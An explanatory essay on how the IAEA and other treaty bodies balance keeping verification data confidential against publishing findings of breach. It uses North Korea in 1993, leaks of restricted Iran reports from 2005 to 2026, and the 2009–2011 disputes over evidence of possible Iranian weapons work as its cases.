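# Confidential Verification Data and Public Findings of Treaty Breach

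## Who sees the evidence when a treaty breach is found

Many arms control treaties give inspectors the right to enter factories, laboratories and military bases to check that a government is keeping its promises. Verification data include the measurements, samples, images, records and instrument logs that inspectors collect, as well as what governments declare about themselves. Most of this material is unrelated to any violation, but it can show how a company runs a chemical process or how an army lays out a base, so governments admit inspectors on the understanding that it will stay confidential. When the data do point to a breach, other governments and the public have to judge the accusation without seeing the evidence. Aviation safety auditors and the bodies that police money laundering face similar problems, as would the inspectors of any international agreement on AI.

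The choice of inspector depends largely on how many states have joined the treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Chayes (2021) is less optimistic, writing that reliance on an international organisation has raised doubts about objectivity and competence and has itself become a cause of distrust.

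An organisation that verifies a treaty has a secretariat of permanent staff, who inspect and write reports, and a governing board of member states, which receives those reports and decides on them. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear facilities, the governing board is the 35-member Board of Governors.

### From a waste sample to the newspapers

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. The treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, and a dispute began within months. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, described the history of the dispute to the UN Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) has published. The briefing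 shows how one piece of evidence passed from the laboratory to the press.

The evidence began as raw verification data. North Korea had declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Separation leaves waste behind, and the composition of both plutonium and waste depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so the products of one campaign should match. Inspectors sampled both at the plant in Nyongbyon and found that they did not. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. There should therefore be undeclared plutonium to match the waste, and unseen waste to match the declared plutonium. The inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

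Few people normally see confidential verification data. Under an IAEA safeguards text (2026), staff may disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised because of their safeguards duties. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes the model agreement for NPT members as generally barring the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The inspected government is better placed than other governments to see the evidence, since it can send escorts with the inspectors and watch what they take away.

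For about seven months the agency pursued the mismatch mainly with North Korea. This is quiet diplomacy, which means raising a suspected breach privately with the state concerned before, or instead of, making it public. The agency wanted samples from two sites at Nyongbyon that looked like waste stores. It first asked for an informal visit, which Blix thought less dramatic than a special inspection, the formal procedure for getting access to places and records that routine inspections don't cover. Satellite pictures from a third party formed part of the case for going there. They were taken while one of the buildings was under construction and showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. North Korean hosts had told two visiting IAEA officials that the building had a single storey.

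After North Korea failed to accept a special inspection, Blix took the matter to the Board in February 1993, and the secretariat put the evidence in its report. The Board met in closed session because the experts' account included confidential safeguards material. Members heard the details of the mismatch and saw the satellite pictures.

Secretariat reports are normally written for member states. When the press accused the IAEA of withholding information on Iran, the agency explained that its reports leave out some technical detail and that staff supply more of it in briefings open only to member states (IAEA, 2009). The reports usually carry a restricted distribution marking, which limits them to member states but is not equivalent to a national secrecy classification. For example, the Director General's report on Iran of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA,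 2026), is marked "For official use only" and went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel.

In a 1996 proposal quoted by McIntosh and Burr in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, the secretariat conceded that the agency had never defined these markings and that each government applied its own national criteria. The secretariat proposed derestricting most Board papers, or making them public, two years after the year of issue. The proposal excluded papers on closed sessions, and the Board had examined the North Korean evidence in a closed session. The Board adopted a derestriction policy but never published it.

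A secretariat report is the staff's account, whereas a finding of noncompliance is the treaty body's formal conclusion that a party has broken its obligations. At the IAEA, the Board makes that finding. On 1 April 1993 it found that North Korea was in noncompliance and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, so a finding normally reaches a much wider audience than the evidence behind it. The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) was marked restricted on the day it was adopted. A week later the agency reprinted the text in a circular for general distribution, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

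The Board's finding was narrower than the suspicion the samples had raised. Every article of the safeguards agreement that the circular lists as breached concerns cooperation or access. North Korea had refused access to the two sites and the additional records and, by March, ordinary inspections as well. The agency wanted access because of the samples, but the breach was the refusal, and the agency could document that by printing the two sides' letters, which it did in the annexes.

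The evidence had lost most of its detail by the time it became public. The Board had seen the pictures of the building, and the Security Council heard Blix describe them. The April circular's account of the building refers only to "subsequent information" about a level below ground. Its main text gives no measured values for the samples, only the conclusion that the characteristics of the plutonium, the waste and the declared fuel were inconsistent. In November the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported Blix telling a news conference that the waste samples had raised the suspicion that some plutonium was going into weapons development. His statement was plainer than anything in the circular and went further. Some treaty bodies try to control what reaches the public by publishing a summary of a report and sending the full text only to member states.

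### What the secrecy protects

Confidentiality rules cover at least four kinds of secret, and a leak hurts different people in each case.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Disclosure harms the company because competitors get for free what it paid to develop. Under its rule on information bound for the IAEA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs the owner's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with inspectors. According to Greco, chemical manufacturers supported the chemical weapons treaty in principle but pressed its negotiators on the same concern. An AI developer might want to protect its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would guard the model weights much more closely, because they are the learned numbers that make up the model and anyone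 who copies them has it.

Disclosing military secrets harms the inspected state, because its enemies learn where it is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection meant to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also reveal how best to attack it. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

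For both of these kinds of secret, negotiators have developed managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment or restricted areas and records. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), these limits must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that a site holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe had similar arrangements. Greco describes how inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter but needed their escorts' approval to enter. Escorts who denied access to a shrouded object still had to declare whether it held any equipment that the treaty limited. A more technical solution is the information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

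Proliferation-sensitive information is technical detail that would help someone build a prohibited weapon. The inspected state may lose nothing from disclosure, since it already has the knowledge. The harm falls on everyone whom a new possessor of the weapon could threaten. The draft chemical weapons treaty that Greco studied would have allowed the publication of any information with the consent of the state it concerned. Requiring consent is sensible for a company's recipe or the plan of a base, but it offers much less protection when the information is a weapon design. The secretariat that now runs the treaty, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has its own classification system.

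Finally, disclosure can expose sources and methods, meaning how an intelligence service obtained its information. A satellite picture may reveal what the satellite can see, and a stolen document may identify the person who copied it. Disclosure harms the state that supplied the material and any informant it relied on. It may also harm the inspectors if the supplier gives them less next time, which is one of the problems scholars discuss as disclosure dilemmas. According to the IAEA's 2009 statement, the agency shares outside intelligence with the accused state only after vetting it, and only if the provider agrees.

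### Who has to believe the finding

The accused government usually knows the facts, or can find them out, but it needs to be told which sample, which building and which article of the agreement are at issue. An honest government can then correct a mistake. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in first declarations are common and normally clear up on closer investigation. A dishonest government already knows what it did, but it can use these details to judge how much the inspectors know and whether a denial is likely to convince anyone else. The agency attached a list of inconsistencies to its formal request of 9 February 1993, so North Korea had the substance of the case before the Board met.

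Other states need enough technical detail to test the secretariat's reasoning, and some assurance that the secretariat is not working for one of their rivals. A few can compare what they hear with their own intelligence, but the rest depend on the report and the briefing. In February 1993, after seeing the pictures in closed session, the Board adopted without a vote its resolution calling for access.

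The public gets the least evidence and is the least able to use it. In a book from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the author doubts that most people will ever be able to assess monitoring technologies, even with full information. For most citizens, believing a finding therefore means trusting either whoever made it or independent experts who have had enough material to check it. Experts cannot make that check when the data stay confidential.

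Any of these audiences may reject a finding even when it is correct. North Korea answered the February resolution by announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. It called the intelligence about the two sites a US fabrication and accused IAEA officials of abandoning their neutrality. The agency had good grounds to reply that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about possible waste sites. But outsiders could not check that reply without the sample data, which the agency had promised to keep confidential. North Korea, meanwhile, could make any claim it liked about the buildings, since nobody else could enter them.

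More evidence would not necessarily have settled the argument. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* traces much of the frustration over verification to two central ideas, "adequacy" and "trust", which are political or subjective, so groups with different interests will interpret them differently. Two governments can accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on. Treaty bodies also may not rule on what the public wants to know. The Board ruled on access and cooperation, but newspaper readers wanted to know whether North Korea was building a bomb, and the samples could not show whether the amount of plutonium was grams or kilograms.

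### The two pulls

States withhold access if they expect their secrets to leak. Coe and Vaynman model this as a bargaining game between a state that might arm and a state that might monitor it. A deal is viable only if monitoring can meet two requirements at once. It must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state complies, and it must not reveal so much that the second state gains a decisive military advantage and breaks the deal to use it. Their model does not include a secretariat, but a secretariat would presumably ease the problem if it kept secrets reliably. Iran, an inspected state, argued in a letter published by the IAEA that both the credibility of verification and future cooperation depend on the agency's ability to protect confidential information.

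Confidentiality also has a drawback, because outsiders discount a verdict whose evidence they cannot see. In 1991 Greco judged that the IAEA had kept its secrets well, with few cases of alleged misconduct by staff, but he worried that such strict rules could hamper the transparency on which confidence in a treaty depends. More than two decades later, McIntosh and Burr found critics making much the same complaint, that the agency inhibited both informed debate and compliance by withholding even its less sensitive findings. Anna Weichselbraun, a researcher they interviewed who had interned in the agency's safeguards division, thought that it did "incredible work that is not recognized because of a lack of transparency".

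## The IAEA and Iran: restricted reports that reach the press the same day

The researchers whom McIntosh and Burr interviewed wanted the IAEA to publish more, but Iran has complained since 2005 that too much already gets out. Before each quarterly meeting of the Board, the Director General sends member states a restricted report on Iran's nuclear programme, and news agencies have repeatedly quoted it before the Board could discuss it. The delay has shrunk to hours with Iran, from months with the North Korean evidence, which reached the newspapers only in outline.

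### The promises and the duty to report

Iran collected the IAEA's promises of confidentiality in a letter to Director General Rafael Grossi, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2021). The oldest is Article VII.F of the Statute, which prohibits the Director General and staff, as individuals, from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information. Under the staff regulations, their duty of discretion continues after they leave the agency.

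Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974 and published as INFCIRC/214, generally bans the IAEA from publishing or passing on what it learns, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as its responsibilities under the agreement require. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Most of Iran's legal argument depends on the conditions attached to these exceptions.

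The Additional Protocol supplements a safeguards agreement and gives inspectors access to more information and places. Its Article 15 requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for alleged breaches of confidentiality. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally until 2006, and again from January 2016 until February 2021, the same month it invoked Article 15 in its letter to Grossi.

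The Board adopted the confidentiality regime for the whole agency, so the regime doesn't depend on Iran's protocol. In March 1997 the Board endorsed a first document, GOV/2897, and asked the secretariat for more detail. Experts reviewed a draft supplement that November, and the Board then adopted it as GOV/2959. According to Iran's letter, these rules let a state ask the agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and bar the agency from declassifying it without that state's consent.

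These promises are in tension with the Board's duty under the Statute to report noncompliance to the agency's members and the United Nations. A confidentiality rule that let the accused state block such a report would defeat the purpose of that duty. But the duty applies to the noncompliance and does not settle how much of the evidence the Board should include. And for most of the past two decades, the agency's reports on Iran have been regular updates rather than notices of a breach.

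### From the Director General to the news agencies

The Board decides much of what goes into a quarterly report. In November 2025 it asked Grossi to include the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and its centrifuge inventories. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the report of 4 June, Grossi put Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. He also reported that the agency had observed, in commercial satellite images, regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored such material.

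Member governments get the report through a website called GovAtom. By Iran's count in 2021, more than 1,000 people had access to the site, including some who had left their country's mission in Vienna but still had active accounts. Board documents also go to the United Nations and several other international organisations, so a reporter has many possible sources.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, GOV/2026/63, reached the press the day it was circulated. The agency sent it to member states that Friday, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), whose reporter had seen a copy. Reuters also had a copy, and CNA in Singapore published the Reuters story as *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) at 18:11 local time, or 11:11 in Vienna. The Board met the following Wednesday, according to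 JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

Officially, a report stays restricted until the Board decides otherwise. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported on Iran at the Security Council's request in 2006, the agency announced that it could not release the text unless both the Board and the Council agreed (*Report on Iran Nuclear Safeguards Sent to Agency's Board*, Scoop, 2006). The Board can now lift restrictions quickly, as it did at its meeting on 10 June 2026 for the report of 4 June.

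Other Board papers take far longer to become public. In 1996 the secretariat proposed derestricting most of them after two years. Besides papers on closed sessions, the proposal excluded the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, any document with a "legal impediment" to its distribution, and anything else the Board chose to name. The Board could release these later if the reason for restricting them no longer applied. The exception for legal impediments could be broad, since a state that reads Article 5 as requiring its consent could claim that every report about it qualifies. The Board's policy is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how it deals with this. McIntosh and Burr got only a one-line description from an agency official, which referred to "most" Board documents without specifying which.

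Researchers found that by 2015 the Board had released very few restricted documents. People with experience of the agency blamed a cautious secretariat, a lack of staff, fear that outsiders would misunderstand technical material, and the right of states to ask for confidentiality. The Iran reports were an exception. One dated 19 February 2015 leaked, and the agency released it on 4 March after a member state asked for its derestriction during the Board meeting. The Board's minutes from the 1950s were still closed in Vienna, although historians could read some of them in the American and British national archives. Political interest therefore seems to affect which documents become public more than their age or sensitivity does.

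### The leaks of 2005 and 2020

Iran dates its formal complaints from September 2005. On 2 September ElBaradei issued the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The next day the Los Angeles Times (2005) described its contents, including how little the agency knew about any centrifuge work Iran had done between 1995 and 2002. On 12 September Iran protested that Western media always released these reports before the Board met. It asked the agency to protect its information better in view of "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities".

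The IAEA published Iran's protest as INFCIRC/657, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran presented the attached document as complementary information to ElBaradei's report, so it was publicly answering a restricted report. It had little choice once the newspapers had the contents, which shows that a leak makes it harder for the accused state to stay silent.

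Two months later a more sensitive report leaked. On 18 November 2005 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had handed over a document with partial instructions for making the core of a nuclear bomb. Iran said that people linked to the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied it unasked. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the story, datelined the same day. The American ambassador to the agency said that the disclosure raised concerns about weapons work, while other diplomats and an American nuclear expert wanted more investigation first. Readers at that point had only a few extracts, but by 21 November a blog had posted the full text of the IAEA (2005) report, with its restricted markings, three days before the Board was due to discuss it.

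Some of the detail also became public through official channels. A Security Council document, United Nations (2006), cites the November report and describes the agency's continuing search for the source of enriched uranium particles that inspectors had found in Iran. In its 2021 letter, Iran also complained that the Council released reports before the Board had decided to release them.

Russia made its own complaint on 5 June 2020. Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to the international organisations in Vienna, said that Western news agencies had published extracts from a report on Iran minutes after Board members received it. He said the IAEA's confidentiality regime was "absolutely not working", according to *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* by the Russian news agency TASS. TASS added that a similar report had leaked on 3 March. The June extracts included the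 size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, almost eight times the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal, and a demand for access to two sites.

### The finding of 2025 and the referral of 2026

A formal finding of noncompliance took much longer. In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25). On 12 June the Board found Iran in noncompliance because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

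As with North Korea in 1993, the breach was a failure to cooperate. Inspectors had found uranium traces at undeclared sites and Iran had not explained them to the agency's satisfaction. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, which Iran denies, but the Board did not rule on that. The resolution gives the verdict and the type of breach, but refers to a longer document, GOV/2025/25, for the details a reader needs to judge whether the verdict was fair.

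Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Board waited nearly fifteen months to refer the breach to the Security Council. Although the Statute makes reporting a duty, the referral needed a separate resolution, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The Board adopted it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and 8 members abstaining. The remaining member was behind on its payments and did not vote, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

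The Board voted behind closed doors. Diplomats gave reporters the result on condition of anonymity, and the Associated Press had seen the draft resolution. In the resolution, the Board asked Grossi to report it and earlier resolutions to every member, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The decision was meant to inform all three, yet the first account of it came from unofficial disclosures.

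The Security Council probably learned little from the referral, since Grossi had been sending it his reports in parallel. But the referral changed Iran's legal position by opening the way to sanctions, although Russia and China can veto them. Iran's mission to the agency dismissed the resolution as political and pointed out that the Board had failed to reach consensus, an argument that did not require it to dispute the uranium traces.

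### Iran's case in its 2021 letter

Iran set out its complaints about the agency most fully in a 2021 letter, INFCIRC/954. It objected that reports and technical briefings contained too much detail, including quantities in grams and information on how facilities were built and operated. It said that "restricted distribution" was too weak a marking and wanted every report on verification in Iran stamped "confidential". It also wanted the reports sent only to members of the Board, by some means other than GovAtom alone, and published only with Iran's prior consent.

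The letter also accused former officials of breaching confidentiality and asked for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, the former head of the safeguards department. Finally, Iran proposed a Confidentiality Commission, like the OPCW's, to monitor how well the agency kept secrets and to settle disputes about confidentiality.

Iran's objection to detail in the reports is the weakest part of its legal case. Article 5 allows the Board to receive only the information the agency needs to give it, and Iran takes this to mean that reports should be brief. But the Board needs enough information to judge whether material is missing, and since November 2025 it has specifically asked for quantities and enrichment levels. If the inspected state could decide what was necessary, it could withhold the most important figures.

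Iran prefers that the agency publish amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms", which, according to the letter, the technical arrangements attached to Iran's agreement allow. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this safeguards unit is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% would come to at most 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. About 63 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, a level suited to power reactors, would give the same figure. Unless the agency listed the types of material separately, the public couldn't tell a stockpile close to weapons grade from a large supply of reactor fuel.

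Iran has a stronger case about who receives the reports. The exception in Article 5 covers the Board and certain staff but does not mention the other member states, which receive the reports because of the Board's own practice. McIntosh and Burr note that some Board documents were once marked "PARTICIPANTS only" and did not go to all members, and that the Board gradually changed its rules to involve states outside it. Restoring the old practice might not stop the leaks, however. The report Ulyanov complained about was, by his account, intended for Board members, and it reached the press within minutes.

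Article 5 also supports Iran on consent. It allows publication of summarised information if the Board approves and the states concerned agree, and a full quarterly report goes well beyond a summary. If the consent rule covers only summaries of nuclear material, and so doesn't apply to a report on compliance, the report would fall under the general ban on publication, which is worse for the agency.

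A better defence of the Board relies on other sources of authority. Once the Board has found noncompliance, the Statute requires it to inform every member and the General Assembly, and it would be odd if the agency could tell them about a breach but not publish the grounds for its finding. Many of the reports also cover Iran's compliance with Security Council resolutions, and the agency treated the release of the 2006 report as a matter for the Board and the Council. Neither argument obviously covers a routine safeguards report unconnected to a finding or a Council mandate. The Board's long practice of derestricting reports doesn't settle the question either. Practice can shape the meaning of an agreement when both parties accept it, but Iran has objected for two decades.

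Iran overreaches when it asks the agency to treat everything inspectors gather there as confidential. By Iran's own account, the 1997 regime lets a state request protection for "a particular document". If a blanket request had the same effect, any state could block publication of all evidence against it before inspectors collected any.

If the leaks continued, requiring Iran's consent would also mean that news agencies kept quoting the reports while the Board could not release an official text for readers to check the quotations against. A Confidentiality Commission might help by investigating leaks, and its findings would carry more weight than accusations between rivals. However, governments would need to cooperate, because the agency can discipline its own staff but not a diplomat who shows a report to a journalist.

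### Who gains from the leaks

After the leak of November 2026, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that American and European pressure had led to repeated early leaks to Western media. He called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in how the agency was run. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his remarks but gave no evidence of who had leaked the report.

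The Iranian outlet Tabnak also published what it called the text of GOV/2026/63, as an exclusive headed *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* ("Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council"). Its version was far fuller than the extracts in the Western press. Tabnak did not name its source, and Iran, as a member state, receives the reports itself. The publication shows that early disclosure can suit people on more than one side, though it doesn't refute Baghaei's charge about earlier leaks.

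The agency has answered complaints about confidentiality in two ways. In 2015 an official told McIntosh and Burr that it could not control what governments and other recipients did with the documents it sent them. In November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency to stress the confidentiality of its work. The agency replied on 12 November that it would protect all confidential information, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but its confidential report on Iran was in the press the next day.

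These replies are compatible if they refer to different things. The agency can restrict inspectors' notes, samples and instrument logs to a limited number of staff. It can't promise the same confidentiality for a report that it sends to every member government. The leaks described here were of such reports, and they revealed stockpile figures, the names of facilities and correspondence with Iran, much of which the Board later released or might have released anyway. The leaks were a serious failure by the standards of Article 5, but they were not leaks of the verification data themselves.

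There is a reasonable public-interest case for the leaks. Critics argue that the agency's secrecy inhibits informed debate, and there were separate disputes in 2009 and 2011 over weapons evidence the agency held. When a report leaks before the Board meets, independent experts can examine its reasoning while governments are still deciding what to do. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer quoted by McIntosh and Burr, wrote that a perceived lack of transparency had fed member states' distrust of the secretariat. Early access to the reports could reduce some of that distrust, at least among people who can follow the technical argument.

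Reading the full report can also correct the impression a headline gives. In November 2026 The Times of Israel led with the agency's inability to confirm that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Tabnak reported that the document was about the agency's inability to verify and did not in itself prove any diversion. Both descriptions are accurate. The full report showed that inspectors had been shut out of almost every site, which explains why the agency could neither clear Iran nor accuse it of diversion.

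But leaked versions are less reliable than official ones. Reuters quoted the agency as calling its lack of information a matter of "serious proliferation concern", whereas the Associated Press quotation omits "serious". Tabnak merged several paragraphs and dated an attack on the heavy water plant at Khondab to 29 March 2026. According to the derestricted June report, Iran had said that the attack took place on 27 March, and the agency saw the damage in satellite pictures on 29 March. These are small errors, but in a dispute about compliance each side will look for mistakes in the other's account. Quick derestriction lets readers correct them, which reduces the influence of whoever leaked the report.

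It is harder to tell whether the leaks have reduced the agency's access. Iran has linked cooperation to confidentiality for years, but it has given other reasons for its recent refusals. It suspended cooperation under a July 2025 law, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the Israeli and American strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). In November 2026 Iran told the agency that inspection talks could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. Leaks may have added to Iran's distrust, but the bombing is enough to explain most of what followed.

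The timing of the strikes is also not evidence that leaks helped the attackers, even though Israel struck the day after the Board's finding and Iran had warned in 2005 that its nuclear information could be useful in an armed attack. The United States and Israel are both members of the agency and receive its reports directly, so they would have learned nothing new from a newspaper quoting those reports.

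The bombed sites pose a harder confidentiality problem than the quarterly reports did before the war. Inspectors who returned to them would learn what had survived, which the governments that bombed them would presumably also like to know. Marc Finaud, a former spokesman for the French foreign ministry, said in Tabnak's interview *نگرانی ایران از جاسوسی آژانس از تاسیسات خسارت دیده قابل درک است* ("Iran's concern about IAEA spying on damaged facilities is understandable") that Iran's fear of such leaks was understandable, but that it still had to let inspectors in and should discuss new procedures with them. In Tabnak's version of the November report, Grossi offered to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns when planning inspections. Even if the two sides agreed on how inspectors should behave at the sites, they would still have to decide how much of what the inspectors saw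 should go into a report that every member state receives.

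## Iran's suspected weapons work, 2009–2015: pressure to publish withheld evidence

Iran complained that the IAEA disclosed too much, but other governments accused the agency of withholding evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. They wanted the agency to publish it. Much of this evidence came from foreign intelligence services, so the agency had obligations to the governments that supplied it as well as to Iran.

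Most of the argument concerned files that the agency calls the alleged studies documentation. It learned of them in 2005 from a member state that it doesn't name. The files run to more than a thousand pages and include letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. They describe studies of high explosives, uranium processing and a redesigned missile warhead. By late 2009 ten countries, mainly the United States and Israel, had given the agency intelligence, according to *Other rumbles in the Iran nuclear storm*, a Reuters analysis in the International Business Times. Iran said that the intelligence was fabricated or that the experiments concerned conventional weapons.

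### The internal analysis of 2009

On 19 August 2009 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported claims by Western diplomats and Israeli officials that inspectors had described new findings in a classified annex that the agency was withholding (Ravid, 2009, *UN Watchdog Hiding Evidence on Iran Nuclear Program*). The agency circulated its next report on Iran on 28 August. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, said that France had attended a technical briefing on evidence of possible bomb work and was surprised to find it missing from the report (Philp, 2009, *France Claims ElBaradei Left Out Evidence of Iran Bomb*).

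Kouchner's complaint implies that his government already knew the substance of the evidence. Heinonen, then head of safeguards, had described some of it to member states in February 2008. So France and Israel probably wanted the agency's endorsement more than its information. A written report to the Board would carry the agency's authority, which an accusation by either government would lack.

The IAEA replied that its reports already described all the outside information that had passed its vetting and that the supplier would let Iran see. It said it had no other information on Iran that had completed this process. It also admitted that it had limited means of verifying such information independently, so it compared each item with other sources and its own findings. ElBaradei, still Director General, told the Board on 9 September that the allegations that the agency had withheld information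 were politically motivated and baseless.

Eight days later the Associated Press published extracts from an internal agency analysis. In *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), the IAEA repeated that it had no concrete proof of a past or present weapons programme in Iran. On 2 October the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published longer extracts in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). These extracts came from a 67-page version of the analysis, which concluded that Iran knew enough to design and produce a workable bomb but could not yet fit one to a missile with any confidence.

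The institute warned that this was a working document by an unknown author, revised at least once, and that its phrase "the Agency assesses" did not mean the agency had approved the assessment. ElBaradei told Reuters that one or two people had written the document and that the department had not discussed it properly.

The critics were right that the agency had a document whose conclusions went well beyond its reports. The agency's statement could also have been accurate, because it covered only information that had finished vetting. But the public could not tell whether vetting was slow because the evidence was weak or because ElBaradei disliked what it implied. Every report needed his agreement, and he said openly that he did not want to provide the context for another war like the one in Iraq. The Heritage Foundation, in *IAEA’s ElBaradei Turns a Blind Eye to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, accused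 him of playing down Iran's violations and politicising the agency.

The leakers had political motives too. *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009), an IPS article on Global Issues, argued that journalists were relying on officials with a clear agenda, just before Western governments began difficult talks on Iran with Russia and China. ElBaradei complained of "a lot of infiltration by intelligence agencies" that wanted the IAEA to adopt their conclusions. These motives are a reason to read the extracts cautiously, but they don't show that the analysis was wrong. The IAEA might have done better to tell the Board that the analysis existed and which parts staff still had to check.

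### The annex of November 2011

Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. In September 2011 he told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the agency's concerns in more detail. He did so in the IAEA report of 8 November, GOV/2011/65, which had a long annex on "possible military dimensions" to Iran's nuclear programme. The Board derestricted the whole document ten days later.

In the annex, the agency first explained why it believed its sources. It had met several times with the supplier of the alleged studies documentation to ask where the files came from and what forensic checks the supplier had done. More than ten member states had provided other material, including financial records, procurement information and details of individuals' travel. The agency had also studied satellite pictures and scientific papers and interviewed people involved, including a member of the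 smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It judged the information to be "overall, credible" because the sources agreed on the technical content, the people and the dates.

The agency then reviewed twelve areas of work. It described an organisation called the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which senior officials had ordered to stop in late 2003. According to the files, engineers under the plan had worked through at least 14 versions of a missile payload chamber. Other sections covered detonators, explosives experiments, a neutron source and preparations useful for a nuclear test. Two member states had also reported computer modelling of a bomb's core in 2008 and 2009, which suggested that some work had continued after the halt.

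For most of these claims, readers could tell whether the agency had seen the evidence itself, because it distinguished between material it had "been able to examine directly" and what a government had told it. It used commercial satellite pictures to check a report that Iran had installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin, a military complex, in 2000. Outside experts could look for a paper on detonators that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference, but they could not check the modelling studies in the same way. The agency said it had seen the results of the calculations but did not print them, which was sensible if the results could help someone else design a weapon.

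The annex did not reproduce the underlying files or name the governments that had supplied them. The agency named Fakhrizadeh, whom it suspected, but did not name a foreign expert it believed had helped Iran. But it gave the approximate dates of the expert's stay in Iran, his field and the project that had officially brought him there, and said he had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. These details would have made him fairly easy to identify. A year later, *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) described him as a former scientist in the Soviet weapons complex and reported that Russia was unhappy with how the agency had handled the information.

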